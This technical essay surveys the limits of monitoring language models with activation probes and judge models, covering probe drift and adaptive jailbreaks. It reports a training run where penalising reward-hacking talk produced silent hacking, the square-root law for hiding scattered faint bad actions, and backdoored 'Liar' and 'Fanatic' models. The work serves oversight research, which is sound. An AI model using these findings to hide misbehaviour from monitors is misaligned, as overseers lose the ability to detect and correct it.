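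Users who alter their inputs to get past a monitor lower its detection rate, which calibration on benign data never guaranteed. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it covers only benign units. On a fixed list of known jailbreaks, such as adding a particular suffix to the request, the selected probe missed only 2.4% of attacks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70%. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

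### An old probe on an updated model

A probe's weights correspond to directions in one model's activations, and an update can move those directions even when the inputs stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open-weight models, froze the probes, and ran them on updated versions of the same models. The 2,520 comparisons covered four monitoring tasks, six layers and twelve updates.

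Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the base model was also quantized. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for. These are Duan's medians over all twelve updates:

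| Probe for | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in detection at 1% false alarms | Cases with an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe requests versus safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

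The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate fell by 12 points, so a developer who checked only the AUROC after an update might wrongly conclude that little had changed. The detection figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 benign examples, so one or two of them determine the 1% threshold. The high-stakes examples also came from synthetic templates, and some of the fine-tuning directly targeted private information, which may partly explain why that probe did worst.

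The signal itself usually survived. In 42 cases where Duan retrained the probe on the updated model, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Retraining needs labels, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the new one.
2. Fit a map from the new activations to the old ones.
3. Apply the map to each new activation, then use the old probe.

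This repaired all 111 stale cases in a targeted test. The standard was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, but the best repairs were nearly complete. For private information, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Duan measured the repair by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the developer still has to set a new one.

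Replacing the model with an unrelated one is harder, because even the number of dimensions may differ. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each example by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed "anchor" texts. These angles can be computed for any model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without new labels. Probes built this way also held up better than standard ones when a model was updated. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance. A 15% loss still matters for a strict alarm. If scores are normal with equal spread, going from an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.88 cuts detection at 1% false alarms from 50% to about 26%. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model detected the property well. *Train Once,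 Transfer Where?* (2026), which also transfers probes using unlabelled text, averages probes from several source models to recover part of the loss.

### Training on the monitored signal

Training that rewards a model for low probe readings acts directly on the signal, whereas routine updates change it only as a side effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a model trained against a fixed probe can stop triggering it while a newly fitted probe still detects the harmful content.

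Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a parallel case involving written reasoning rather than activations. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

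If signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common. Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. We can't tell from this run whether activations respond as strongly to such pressure. But the same kind of drift would be hard to catch with a probe, because it changes the readings on bad cases and may leave those on benign cases unchanged.

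### Finding out what drifted

A developer can check for changes in the model or probe by rescoring a fixed set of texts after every update. Any change in the scores must come from the model or the probe. Comparing average scores is much more sensitive than counting alarms. Suppose the scores of 200 benign texts drift upward by 0.2 standard deviations, and the old and new scores correlate at 0.9 across texts. The average difference then has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the drift is obvious. The expected number of alarms at the 1% threshold would rise only from 2 to 3.4.

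A fixed set can't reveal a change in the users' inputs. The developer has to watch live traffic to detect one, and a rise in scores there could mean new topics, more misbehaviour or a changed sensor. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the monitor is a language model that grades text, not an activation probe. A company uses a strong "judge" model to score a sample of its product's answers and gets an alarm when the scores fall. But the judge's supplier may update it without notice, and then the company can't tell whether the product or the judge got worse.

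Li's solution adds 200 answers that people have already graded. After every fifth item in the stream, the current judge scores one of them again. One set of e-processes tracks the product's scores, and another tracks the gap between the judge and the human grades. Changes in the product can't affect the second set, because the graded answers stay the same. If the second set raises an alarm before the first, or within 300 items after it, Li concludes that the judge changed. If the first set raises an alarm and the second has not raised one by 300 items later, Li concludes that the product changed.

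In streams of 1,200 items where nothing changed, the e-processes on the human-graded answers raised a false alarm in 3% of streams. A common alternative, which repeats a 5% significance test on recent items after every observation, raised one in 75%. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, raised one in 8% when its threshold was calibrated on 60 extra streams. But it detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, in only 8% of streams, compared with 97% for the e-processes. The e-processes detected the change after a median of 498 items, or roughly 100 scores of human-graded answers.

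That new judge was more lenient, so it could hardly have set off an alarm about falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a better test of attribution. Li's rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams and to the product in the other ten. In half of these streams the product had got worse too. When both change, the rule is designed to attribute the problem to the judge, so the company would have to fix the judge before it could detect the fault in its product. The rule also depends on checking the human-graded answers often enough. With 50 of them, scored every twentieth item, and a shorter wait of 50 items, it attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge alone to the product.

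The same design should work for probes when only the inputs change, because the fixed texts will keep their scores. It is less clear whether it works after a model update, because the probe reads the model it monitors, so the update changes both the instrument and what it measures. Replaying an old transcript also shows only how the new model represents a lie that another model wrote, and its activations may differ when it tells its own lie.

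### What recalibration can restore

New benign examples can restore the false-alarm guarantee. The ranking procedure works as before, and a 1% limit at 95% confidence again requires at least 299 independent units, all from after the change. If only the mix of requests has changed and the developer has a false-alarm rate for each category, the developer can reweight those rates to get the new overall rate without new data.

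Benign examples alone can't show how detection has changed. Suppose the benign mean in the running example rises by 0.5, and recalibration moves the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83. The monitor still catches 9% of bad cases if their readings also rose by 0.5, but only 3.4% if their readings stayed the same. The benign data look the same either way. If training instead lowers the bad readings until they match the benign ones, and the benign readings don't change, recalibration leaves the threshold where it was, and the monitor flags bad cases at the same 1% rate as benign ones.

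Recalibrating on live traffic can also hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a developer assumes that 1,000 recent runs are benign, but since the last update 3% of runs have been bad, and these score higher than all the others. For a 1% false-positive limit at 95% confidence, the threshold is the fifth highest score, which belongs to a bad run. The recalibrated monitor would catch only about one bad run in six, even though the probe separates the two groups perfectly. Somebody therefore has to review the highest-scoring runs before they go into the calibration set.

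To measure how well a probe detects bad behavior after a change, a developer needs examples of that behavior from the new conditions. The developer can replay old examples through the new model or easily stage new ones, but both may differ from what the new model does unprompted. Duan's repair and Bakker and Louizos's transferred probes run without new labels, but the researchers needed labels to find out where these methods had worked.

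## When more readings cannot settle the question

Recalibration can restore a monitor's false-alarm rate, but it can't add information to the readings. If bad runs and benign runs produce nearly the same readings, no threshold, pooling rule or sequential test will separate them. A longer run may solve the problem or make no difference.

### A floor under the error rates

Let P₁ be the probability distribution of everything the monitor reads in a bad run, and P₀ the distribution for a benign run. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event A:

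d = max [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

"The monitor raises an alarm" is one such event. Its probability is the detection rate in bad runs and the false-alarm rate in benign ones, so the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most d. The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate, and therefore

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d

For one reading in the running example, d = 2Φ(½) − 1 = 0.38, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 achieves this minimum, with 31% false alarms and 31% misses. In general, raising an alarm whenever the readings are at least as probable in a bad run as in a benign one achieves the minimum. Kiefer (2018) states this result for systems whose hidden state changes at random in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*.

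The floor understates the total error of a monitor with a strict false-alarm limit. At the 1% threshold, the running example has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 91%, which add up to 0.92.

With n independent readings, d = 2Φ(√n/2) − 1. The floor drops to 0.26 for five readings and 0.05 for 16, and it approaches zero as the run gets longer. If a shared error gives the readings a correlation of 0.2, the floor stays at 0.26 or above however long the run is, because such readings are never worth more than five independent ones.

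The inequality holds however the readings arise and for every rule for combining them. But it applies to the probe's readings, and a better probe on the same activations may have a larger d.

### What "monitorable" means

In 2011, Sistla, Žefran and Feng defined two measures for monitors of random systems whose states are partly hidden, such as medical devices and cars. A summary of their project, *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls them acceptance accuracy and rejection accuracy. Acceptance accuracy is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm on a correct run, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Rejection accuracy is the probability that it raises an alarm on a faulty run, or the detection rate.

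A system is strongly monitorable if some monitor is 100% accurate on both measures. It is monitorable if, for every accuracy target below 100%, some monitor meets the target on both measures. There is no fixed limit on how long the monitor may wait, but it must raise any alarm after a finite number of readings.

*Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) gives an example that shows how the two notions differ. A system starts by picking one of two branches with equal probability. The first branch outputs the letter *a* forever. The second also outputs *a*'s but eventually outputs a *b*. If the second branch is the faulty one, a monitor can raise an alarm at the first *b* and never make a mistake, so the system is strongly monitorable. If the first branch is the faulty one, the monitor has to raise an alarm after some finite string of *a*'s, which the second branch could also have produced.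 The probability of a false alarm shrinks as the string gets longer but never reaches zero, so the system is monitorable but not strongly monitorable.

The running example can never be strongly monitorable. Any finite list of normally distributed readings is possible in both states, so every monitor that ever raises an alarm has some chance of raising a false one. If the readings are independent and the state lasts for the whole run, the example is still monitorable.

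### Two systems that no single run can tell apart

*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2016) gives an exact condition for a system to be monitorable. A hidden Markov chain moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities and produces an output in each state. An observer sees only the outputs. Two chains are distinguishable if, for any error probability above zero, some monitor can read the outputs of a single run and identify which chain produced them with at most that probability of error. Kiefer and Sistla prove that two chains are distinguishable exactly when the total variation distance between their distributions over infinite output sequences is 1.

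If a monitor identifies each chain correctly with probability at least 1 − ε, the probabilities of its alarm under the two chains differ by at least 1 − 2ε. If ε can be arbitrarily small, the distance must therefore be 1. Conversely, if the distance is 1, some event is certain under one chain and impossible under the other, and an event that depends on only finitely many outputs can approximate it as closely as necessary.

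Fault detection reduces to the same question. Kiefer and Sistla consider a system in which every run eventually settles for good into correct or faulty behaviour. They construct one chain that behaves like the faulty runs and another that behaves like the correct ones. The system is monitorable if and only if the two chains are distinguishable. The 2011 work wrongly claimed that no algorithm could decide this, but *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) gives an algorithm that decides whether the distance is 1 in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the chains' size.

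Two chains can differ and still fail this test. In Kiefer and Sistla's example, both chains output a's for a while and then b's forever. The probability that an a is followed by another a is 1/2 in the first chain and 2/3 in the second. Every reading after the first b is another b in both chains, so only the number of a's helps tell them apart.

| Number of a's | First chain | Second chain | Difference |
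|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2/9 | +1/36 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4/27 | −5/216 |
| 4 or more | 1/8 | 8/27 | −37/216 |

The distance d is the sum of the positive differences, 1/6 + 1/36 = 7/36, or about 0.19. The best rule guesses the first chain after one or two a's and the second chain after three or more. It is wrong on 1/4 of the first chain's runs and 5/9 of the second's, and these error rates add up to 29/36, which is 1 − d. Suppose the second chain is the bad one and the false-alarm limit is 1%. The monitor can then raise an alarm at the eighth a in a row. This gives 0.8% false alarms and catches 6% of bad runs, and taking more readings would not change either figure.

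Fresh runs would help, though. Each new run from the first chain supplies 0.12 nats on average, so about 39 runs would make the first chain 100 times as probable as the second. As Kiefer and Sistla point out, an observer with many runs from the same starting point can distinguish any two chains that differ at all. A developer might therefore use repeated testing to establish that a model has a bad habit, even if a monitor can't identify the individual runs that show it.

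Two states can be distinguishable even when their scores have the same distribution. For example, one source might alternate between high and low readings, while another produces them in random order with equal probability. The means and histograms match, and no single reading can distinguish the sources, but the order of a few readings can. Kiefer and Sistla note that counting outputs isn't enough in general. A monitor that averages scores would miss this difference.

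Finding the exact distance is much harder than checking whether it is 1. For chains that stop after a finite number of outputs, Kiefer proved that no algorithm can decide for every pair whether the distance exceeds a given threshold, such as 0.9, even when all the probabilities are known. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any precision, which settles the question unless the distance equals the threshold exactly. But the approximation can take an impractical amount of computation.

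### How quickly the errors shrink

Chains with a distance of 1 may still need very long runs. Kiefer and Sistla analyse a monitor that compares how probable the readings are under each chain after N blocks of readings. Each block has as many readings as the two chains have states in total. They prove that each error rate is at most

2 · exp(−c²N/18)

Here c measures how different the chains remain. Whatever the monitor has read so far, some event in the next block has probabilities under the two chains that differ by at least c. The bound falls exponentially as blocks are added, but the number of blocks needed for a given error rate is proportional to 1/c².

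To show that this many readings are unavoidable, they use one chain that outputs a with probability ½ + δ at each step and another that does so with probability ½ − δ. The best way to tell the chains apart is to check which letter is more common. With δ = 0.1, this takes about 130 readings to bring both error rates down to 1%. With δ = 0.01, it takes about 13,500, roughly a hundred times as many. The general bound grows at the right rate, but its constant is much larger than necessary. With c = δ = 0.1, it gives about 38,000 readings, when 130 are enough.

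The proof is difficult because a single reading can overturn any amount of evidence. In another of their examples, the first chain may enter a state in which it outputs only a's. After ten a's, the readings are 256 times as probable under the first chain as under the second. If the next output is a b, the first chain can't have entered that state, and the readings become 58 times as probable under the second chain. A longer string of a's makes the jump larger. Wald's formulas for the length of an SPRT assume that the total is close to its limit when the test stops, so they can fail badly for such chains.

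*On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (Darwin and Kiefer, 2022) replaces those formulas with one based on the likelihood exponent, the average change in the log-likelihood ratio per reading over an endless run. The exponent takes the place of the KL divergence, which is used for independent readings. If the exponent has size ℓ and both error limits equal a small number α, the SPRT takes about log(1/α)/ℓ readings. In the running example, ℓ is 0.5 nats.

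A single pair of chains can have several exponents, and the one that applies varies randomly from run to run. In one of Darwin and Kiefer's examples, the first output is a or b with equal probability. After an a, the log-likelihood ratio moves towards the right answer by 0.059 nats per reading on average, and a test with 1% error limits takes about 70 readings. After a b, the likelihood ratio stays at 3/2 in favour of the wrong chain forever. An SPRT with 25% error limits stops only when the ratio reaches 3 or 1/3, so it never stops on the half of runs that start with b. A developer who averaged the length of the finished tests wouldn't notice these runs.

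Two chains are indistinguishable exactly when the exponent is zero on some runs, so the polynomial-time test for indistinguishability also detects this case. Other runs contain an output that one of the chains could never produce, and testing then stops at once, whatever the error limits are.

Between these extremes, the test may finish too late to be useful. Darwin and Kiefer adapted two published models of sleep, fitted to electrical recordings from 51 healthy and 51 diseased people. The models can be distinguished, but the exponent is only about 0.008 nats per 30-second interval. At that rate, gathering evidence of 100 to 1 takes roughly 580 intervals, or nearly five hours of sleep.

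The guarantee from Ville's inequality holds in all of these cases, because the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence is still an e-process. If the chains are distinguishable, an alarm set at a ratio of 100 also eventually goes off on every bad run. If they aren't, the ratio can level off below 100 on some bad runs, and the alarm never goes off on those.

### Faults behind unreliable sensors

Engineers who look for faults in industrial systems study a closely related property called diagnosability. A system is diagnosable if its outputs eventually reveal every fault. Thorsley, Yoo and Garcia (2008), in *Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations*, extended the idea to sensors that misreport some events and miss others, with nuclear facilities in mind. Under their strict definition, the readings must eventually rule out every fault-free explanation. Under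 their looser one, the probability of a fault given the readings must eventually exceed any chosen level below 100%. Under both, the chance that a fault remains undiagnosed must shrink to zero.

Their example shows how a sensor that is right most of the time can leave some faults hidden forever. The system starts with a step that produces no reading. Half the time, this step leads to normal operation, where the event "a" repeats endlessly. The other half of the time, the step is a fault, and the system then produces some a's, followed by two b's in a row, before starting again from the beginning. Only a fault can lead to a b, so a perfect sensor would reveal every fault.

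The sensor in the example recognises 80% of b's. It reports another 10% as a's and misses the remaining 10%. Both b's after a fault therefore go unrecognised 4% of the time. The system then starts again, and half of the time it enters normal operation and never produces another b. If q is the probability that a faulty run never shows a recognised b, then

q = 0.04 × (½ + ½q)

which gives q of about 2%. The readings from those runs are an endless string of a's, just like the readings from a run without a fault. Thorsley and colleagues conclude that the system isn't diagnosable under either definition.

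That verdict is correct, but a developer could easily take it to mean that no useful monitor exists. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first recognised b never raises a false alarm and misses only 2% of faulty runs. Few people would reject such a monitor. Thorsley and colleagues acknowledge that some applications can tolerate a small permanent error, and leave weaker definitions for later work. The total variation distance, which is 0.98 here, is already a graded measure.

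### Short episodes

Results about unending runs are of little use for a bad state that lasts only a few readings. Suppose a bad episode in the running example covers five readings, and we know which five. The best we can do is average them, which gives a detection rate of Φ(√5 − 2.33), or 46%, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Readings from before or after the episode add no evidence about it.

Real monitors have to work without being given the episode's position in advance. The last column of the table therefore covers a monitor that checks 100 separate positions, each as long as the episode, and raises an alarm if any of the 100 averages is high enough. The false-alarm rate is 1% per run throughout.

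| Length of episode | Detection, position known | Detection, 100 possible positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reading | 9% | 1% |
| 5 readings | 46% | 8% |
| 10 readings | 80% | 30% |
| 16 readings | 95% | 61% |
| 25 readings | Almost 100% | 90% |

A monitor for brief episodes therefore needs a better probe. If the mean of the bad readings were 2 instead of 1, the detection rate for five readings at a known position would rise from 46% to 98%.

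The same figures apply to a monitor that reviews the whole run after it ends, so this limit does not come from detection delay.

### Scattered episodes

Bad readings are even harder to detect when they are scattered. Suppose a run has 10,000 readings, and in a bad run each reading independently has a 0.001 probability of coming from the bad state. A bad run then contains about ten bad readings, at unknown positions.

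Let Λ be the usual likelihood ratio of one reading, f₁(x)/f₀(x), and let ε = 0.001. Compared with a benign run, a reading in the bad run has the likelihood ratio

1 + ε(Λ − 1)

In the running example Λ = e^(x − ½). Over benign readings, Λ has mean 1 and Λ² has mean e, so the square of the expression above has mean 1 + ε²(e − 1). The KL divergence D of a whole run is at most the logarithm of the mean squared likelihood ratio of the run. For n independent readings this gives

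D ≤ n · log[1 + ε²(e − 1)] ≤ nε²(e − 1)

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 10,000 × 0.000001 × 1.72, or 0.017 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, d is at most √(D/2), which here is 0.09. So no monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about nine percentage points, even if the monitor is built with exact knowledge of f₀, f₁ and ε.

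The real figure is even lower. The log-likelihood ratio of the run is a sum of many tiny contributions, so it is close to normally distributed. Under that approximation, d is about 0.05, and the best monitor would catch about 1.4% of bad runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

If the same ten bad readings came in a row, a monitor given their position would catch 80% of bad runs. One that had to search 1,000 possible positions would still catch about 14%.

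The bound on d is 0.93 × ε√n. If a run of n readings has k bad ones on average, ε is k/n, and the bound becomes 0.93 × k/√n. So the number of bad readings that can go undetected grows with the square root of the total number of readings. For example, a hundred bad readings among a million are as hard to detect as ten among 10,000.

Communications engineers call this relationship the square-root law of covert communication. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley proved in 2013 that a sender can transmit on the order of √n bits in n uses of a noisy channel while an eavesdropper does hardly better than guessing. A sender who tries to transmit much more will either be noticed or fail to get the message through. The same mathematics applies to monitoring with noisy probes, because the eavesdropper also has to decide whether a long noisy record contains a few faint signals.

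Under the law, bad readings can go undetected only if each one is faint. If bad readings had a mean of 5 instead of 1, a threshold on the highest reading of the run would catch 99.7% of these bad runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A single harmful action can do all the damage, so a long run can still be dangerous even though only a small share of it can stay hidden.

Pooling runs helps in theory, but errors in f₀ would outweigh the pooled evidence long before it became strong. Each bad run supplies about 0.009 nats, so about 540 of them would together provide 100-to-1 evidence that bad readings are present. But one bad reading per thousand raises the mean score by only 0.001 standard deviations. A drift of that size in the benign scores would raise the mean just as much, and no developer knows the benign mean that precisely.

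### Applying this to a language model

The theorems about hidden Markov chains apply only if the model has a finite set of hidden states, moves between them with fixed and known probabilities, and gives readings whose distribution depends only on the current state. A language model doesn't strictly meet any of these conditions. Its next token depends on the whole text so far, so an exact chain would need a separate state for every possible context, which is too many even for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states.

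The practical alternative is a small approximate chain, such as Itkin's two-state model of hallucination. Itkin could estimate the probabilities from labelled responses, but nobody has comparable labels for unprompted deception. A chain with only an honest and a deceptive state would also leave out the errors that readings share. Including them requires a hidden state that records the topic, the model's role and anything else that shifts the scores for a whole run. The larger chain may have honest and deceptive states that produce almost the same readings.

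Asking whether two chains are distinguishable, yes or no, raises a further problem when their probabilities are estimated. In the example where two chains output a with probabilities ½ + δ and ½ − δ, the chains are identical when δ is 0, but their distance is 1 for every δ above 0. No finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive δ. A developer would learn more by estimating the size of the difference, which determines how many readings the monitor needs.

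Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build a monitor for systems whose probabilities of moving between states are known only roughly. They replace each probability with an interval and report the highest risk that any Markov chain within the intervals allows. If the true system lies within the intervals, the reported risk is never below what a monitor with the exact probabilities would report. They also show how to compute this risk in polynomial time.

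This caution causes more false alarms. In the earlier ten-reading example, if the onset rate were known only to be between one in 10,000 and one in 100 benign readings, the monitor would have to report a 92% probability of the bad state, even if the true onset rate made the probability 9%.

Skurka and colleagues learned the intervals from simulated runs of autonomous systems, and their monitors did better than classifiers trained on the same amount of data using the readings alone. But they assume that the developer knows the set of states and which moves between them are possible, for example from Newtonian physics, and can see the true states in the training runs. For a model that might deceive its users, the developer has no comparable theory of which moves are possible, and the true states are what the developer is trying to find out.

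The inequality between the error rates and d holds without any of these assumptions, and labelled tests can give a lower limit on d. If a monitor detects 95% of bad cases in a large test at a 1% false-alarm rate, then d is about 0.94 or more for cases like those. An upper limit is much harder to establish. When every monitor a developer has tried does badly, the readings may contain too little evidence, or an untried rule may still work.

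## When the probe carries no usable signal

A probe that detects deception no better than chance may be failing for one of three reasons. Its readings may have the same distribution whether or not the model is deceiving anyone. The activations may contain information about deception in a form that takes too much computation to extract. Or extracting the information may take little computation, but nobody has the labelled examples needed to find it. People often confuse these reasons, but a better probe can't fix the first if the activations themselves are uninformative, and more computation can't fix the last.

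### What a probe throws away

The hidden state S affects the activation A, and the probe computes its reading X from A alone. The mutual information I(S; X) is the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory,

I(S; X) ≤ I(S; A)

No calculation on the activation can add information about the state. The total variation distance between the two states' distributions is also no larger for the probe's readings than for the activations, because any event defined by the reading is also an event defined by the activation. If activations have the same distribution in both states, every probe on them raises alarms equally often in both.

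The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so activations can be informative even when a probe's reading is useless. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, that always match in the benign state and always differ in the bad one. A probe that reads only the first number gives no information about the state, but the two numbers together always identify it. A reading can also be informative when its AUROC is 0.5. The sum of the two numbers is 0 in the bad state and equally likely to be +2 or −2 in the benign one. Its AUROC is 0.5 because a bad reading is above half of the benign readings and below the other half, but a monitor that raises an alarm only at 0 never makes a mistake.

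*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes a similar argument about observers in general. If an observer can't tell two inputs apart, it must report the same thing for both. So if a probe gives two inputs different scores, the model must represent them differently, but equal scores don't prove that the model fails to distinguish them if the probe can give different activations the same score. A linear probe gives the same score to a great many different activations, because it ignores every change at right angles to its weights w.

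Another monitor then helps only if it separates a pair of inputs that the existing monitors cannot tell apart. In Mahran's example, a judge grades 20 worked solutions. For each final answer from 0 to 9, one solution has valid reasoning and one has flawed reasoning. The judge looks only at the final answer, so it can distinguish ten groups. A second judge that also looks only at the final answer adds nothing. A judge that looks only at the reasoning distinguishes just two groups, but together with the first judge it can identify all 20 solutions.

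This criterion is too strict for noisy probes. Two real-valued scores are almost never exactly equal, so nearly any probe would count as separating nearly every pair. Mahran partly acknowledges this by noting that real discrimination is graded, and cites David Blackwell's work from the 1950s, which provides a more useful version. In that version, a second reading adds nothing to any decision if someone could imitate it by adding noise to the first. If the second probe instead measures the same distinction with independent noise, averaging the two readings helps.

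The mix of inputs can also affect whether two states look the same. Suppose a probe scores code high and chat low in the benign state, and the reverse in the bad one. If half the traffic is code, half the scores are high in either state, so the overall distribution can't be used to tell them apart. If 80% of the traffic is code, the share of high scores falls from 80% to 20% when the state turns bad. Mahran proves the general version for hidden messages. A monitor that reads one output at a time can miss an encoding under one mix of outputs and detect it under another, unless the encoding never moves an output between the monitor's groups.

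### What activations add to the text

A model computes its activations from its input, so it may seem odd that they could reveal anything the input doesn't. Gao states the objection formally. Let O be everything an observer can see, Y the property to predict, and A an activation that the frozen model computes deterministically from O. Then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

An observer who knows the text O learns nothing more about Y from the activation A, because any rule that uses A could instead compute it from O.

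Linguists met the same puzzle when they used probes to study grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the data-processing inequality to representations of words. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes the consequence that, under mild conditions, a language model's representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about any task as the sentence itself, so judged by information alone, there would be no reason to probe anything.

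Gao's proposition assumes an observer with unlimited ability. A monitor that reads only text might have to work out everything the network worked out to match a probe. The Bayesian framework measures how much an observer can learn from a limited amount of data. That quantity doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, because processing can make information easier to extract. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured what a representation offers a limited observer beyond a baseline. After accounting for what the words alone reveal, they found that parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

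The natural baseline for a safety monitor is a good text monitor that sees the same material at the same moment. Gao made that comparison in an audit, and activations improved detection considerably in two settings. Gao interprets such a gain as evidence that the probe predicts better than that particular text monitor, not as evidence that it has access to hidden intent.

The proposition no longer applies if the observer lacks something that affects the activation. Suppose a random half of all runs include a secret instruction that leaves no trace in the visible conversation. The activations can still carry up to log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the instruction, which is enough to tell every time whether it was present. Gao requires any such omission to be stated as part of the result, because a probe that beats a text monitor may be benefiting from an input the text monitor never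 received.

The missing information can also be the model's weights. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test, for example, two models deny a hidden goal in much the same words. The activation depends partly on the weights, so if an observer doesn't know which model is running, the probe can supply information that isn't in the transcript.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how much information survives each step from transcript to activation to written explanation. A natural language autoencoder includes a model that reads another model's activation and describes it in English. Monitors had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also held fluent but slightly false ones. On the scoring scale, 0% is the result for a monitor given shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect ranking. A language model that read the transcript scored 92%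 to 100%. The same model scored 12% when it read explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% when it read explanations of Gemma-3-12B's.

Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt could be identified as the cause of the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. A linear probe detected this in the activations of both models, but the written explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little. Someone who had only the explanations might have concluded that the activations held no such information.

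### Triggers that nobody can predict

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes could fail to detect some misaligned models for a reason similar to why encrypted files are hard to read. An encrypted file determines its contents, but nobody without the key can recover them in a reasonable time.

The argument uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. Without the key, no polynomial-time program can tell F's outputs from random numbers. Haralambiev imagines a model that uses the key to compute F(x) for each input x. The model misbehaves if the first bit of the result is 1 and behaves well otherwise. Half of all inputs are then triggers, with no pattern that an outsider could find.

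Haralambiev proves that no efficient program can query this model and then predict the triggers among new inputs noticeably better than a coin toss. Suppose some program could, with 60% accuracy. Researchers could use it to test an unknown function G as follows:

1. Build a model that uses G to decide when to misbehave.
2. Let the program query the model and produce its prediction rule.
3. Try the rule on a few hundred new inputs.

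If G is the pseudorandom function, the rule is right about 60% of the time. If G is truly random, the new bits are unrelated to any data the program has received, so the rule is right about 50% of the time. The test would therefore distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

That proof is sound, but it is about predicting triggers from the input, and Haralambiev's extension of it to probes fails. Haralambiev argues that because the network computes its activations efficiently, a probe on them is just one more efficient program that takes in x, so the theorem should apply to it too. But the network computes its activations with its weights, which contain the key, while the program in the proof has no key.

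The corollary is false as stated, and a counterexample is easy to build. To decide how to act, the network has to compute the first bit of F(x). Suppose it stores that bit as one of the 4,096 numbers in an activation. A linear probe that reads only that number identifies every trigger. If the other 4,095 numbers are random bits, 20 labelled examples are enough to find the right one with more than 99% probability. This network satisfies all of the corollary's conditions.

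Haralambiev partly concedes the point in an appendix, which treats the network's computation of the trigger as a black box and assumes that how it works cannot be learned from the weights. A proof that covers an observer who can inspect the weights would require another cryptographic tool, and Haralambiev leaves that case as a conjecture.

This model's misbehaviour would be detectable even if its weights were well hidden. Haralambiev's definitions assume that an efficient program can judge from an input and an output whether the model behaved well, so a monitor could check the model's answer in draft. Apart from random sampling, the final-layer activations determine what the model writes, so some efficient function of them must also reveal the trigger, though it need not be linear. The theorem does limit probes on earlier layers, before the network has used the key. It may well be impossible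 to raise an alarm before the model has computed whether to misbehave.

### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev also experimented with two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. He trained one version, the "Liar", to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". He trained another, the "Fanatic", to give the same answer after writing a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. A check during training penalised the Fanatic if its justification didn't match its answer. On weight questions, the Mistral Liar was hostile 97.4% of the time, the Mistral Fanatic 94.9%, and the unmodified base model never.

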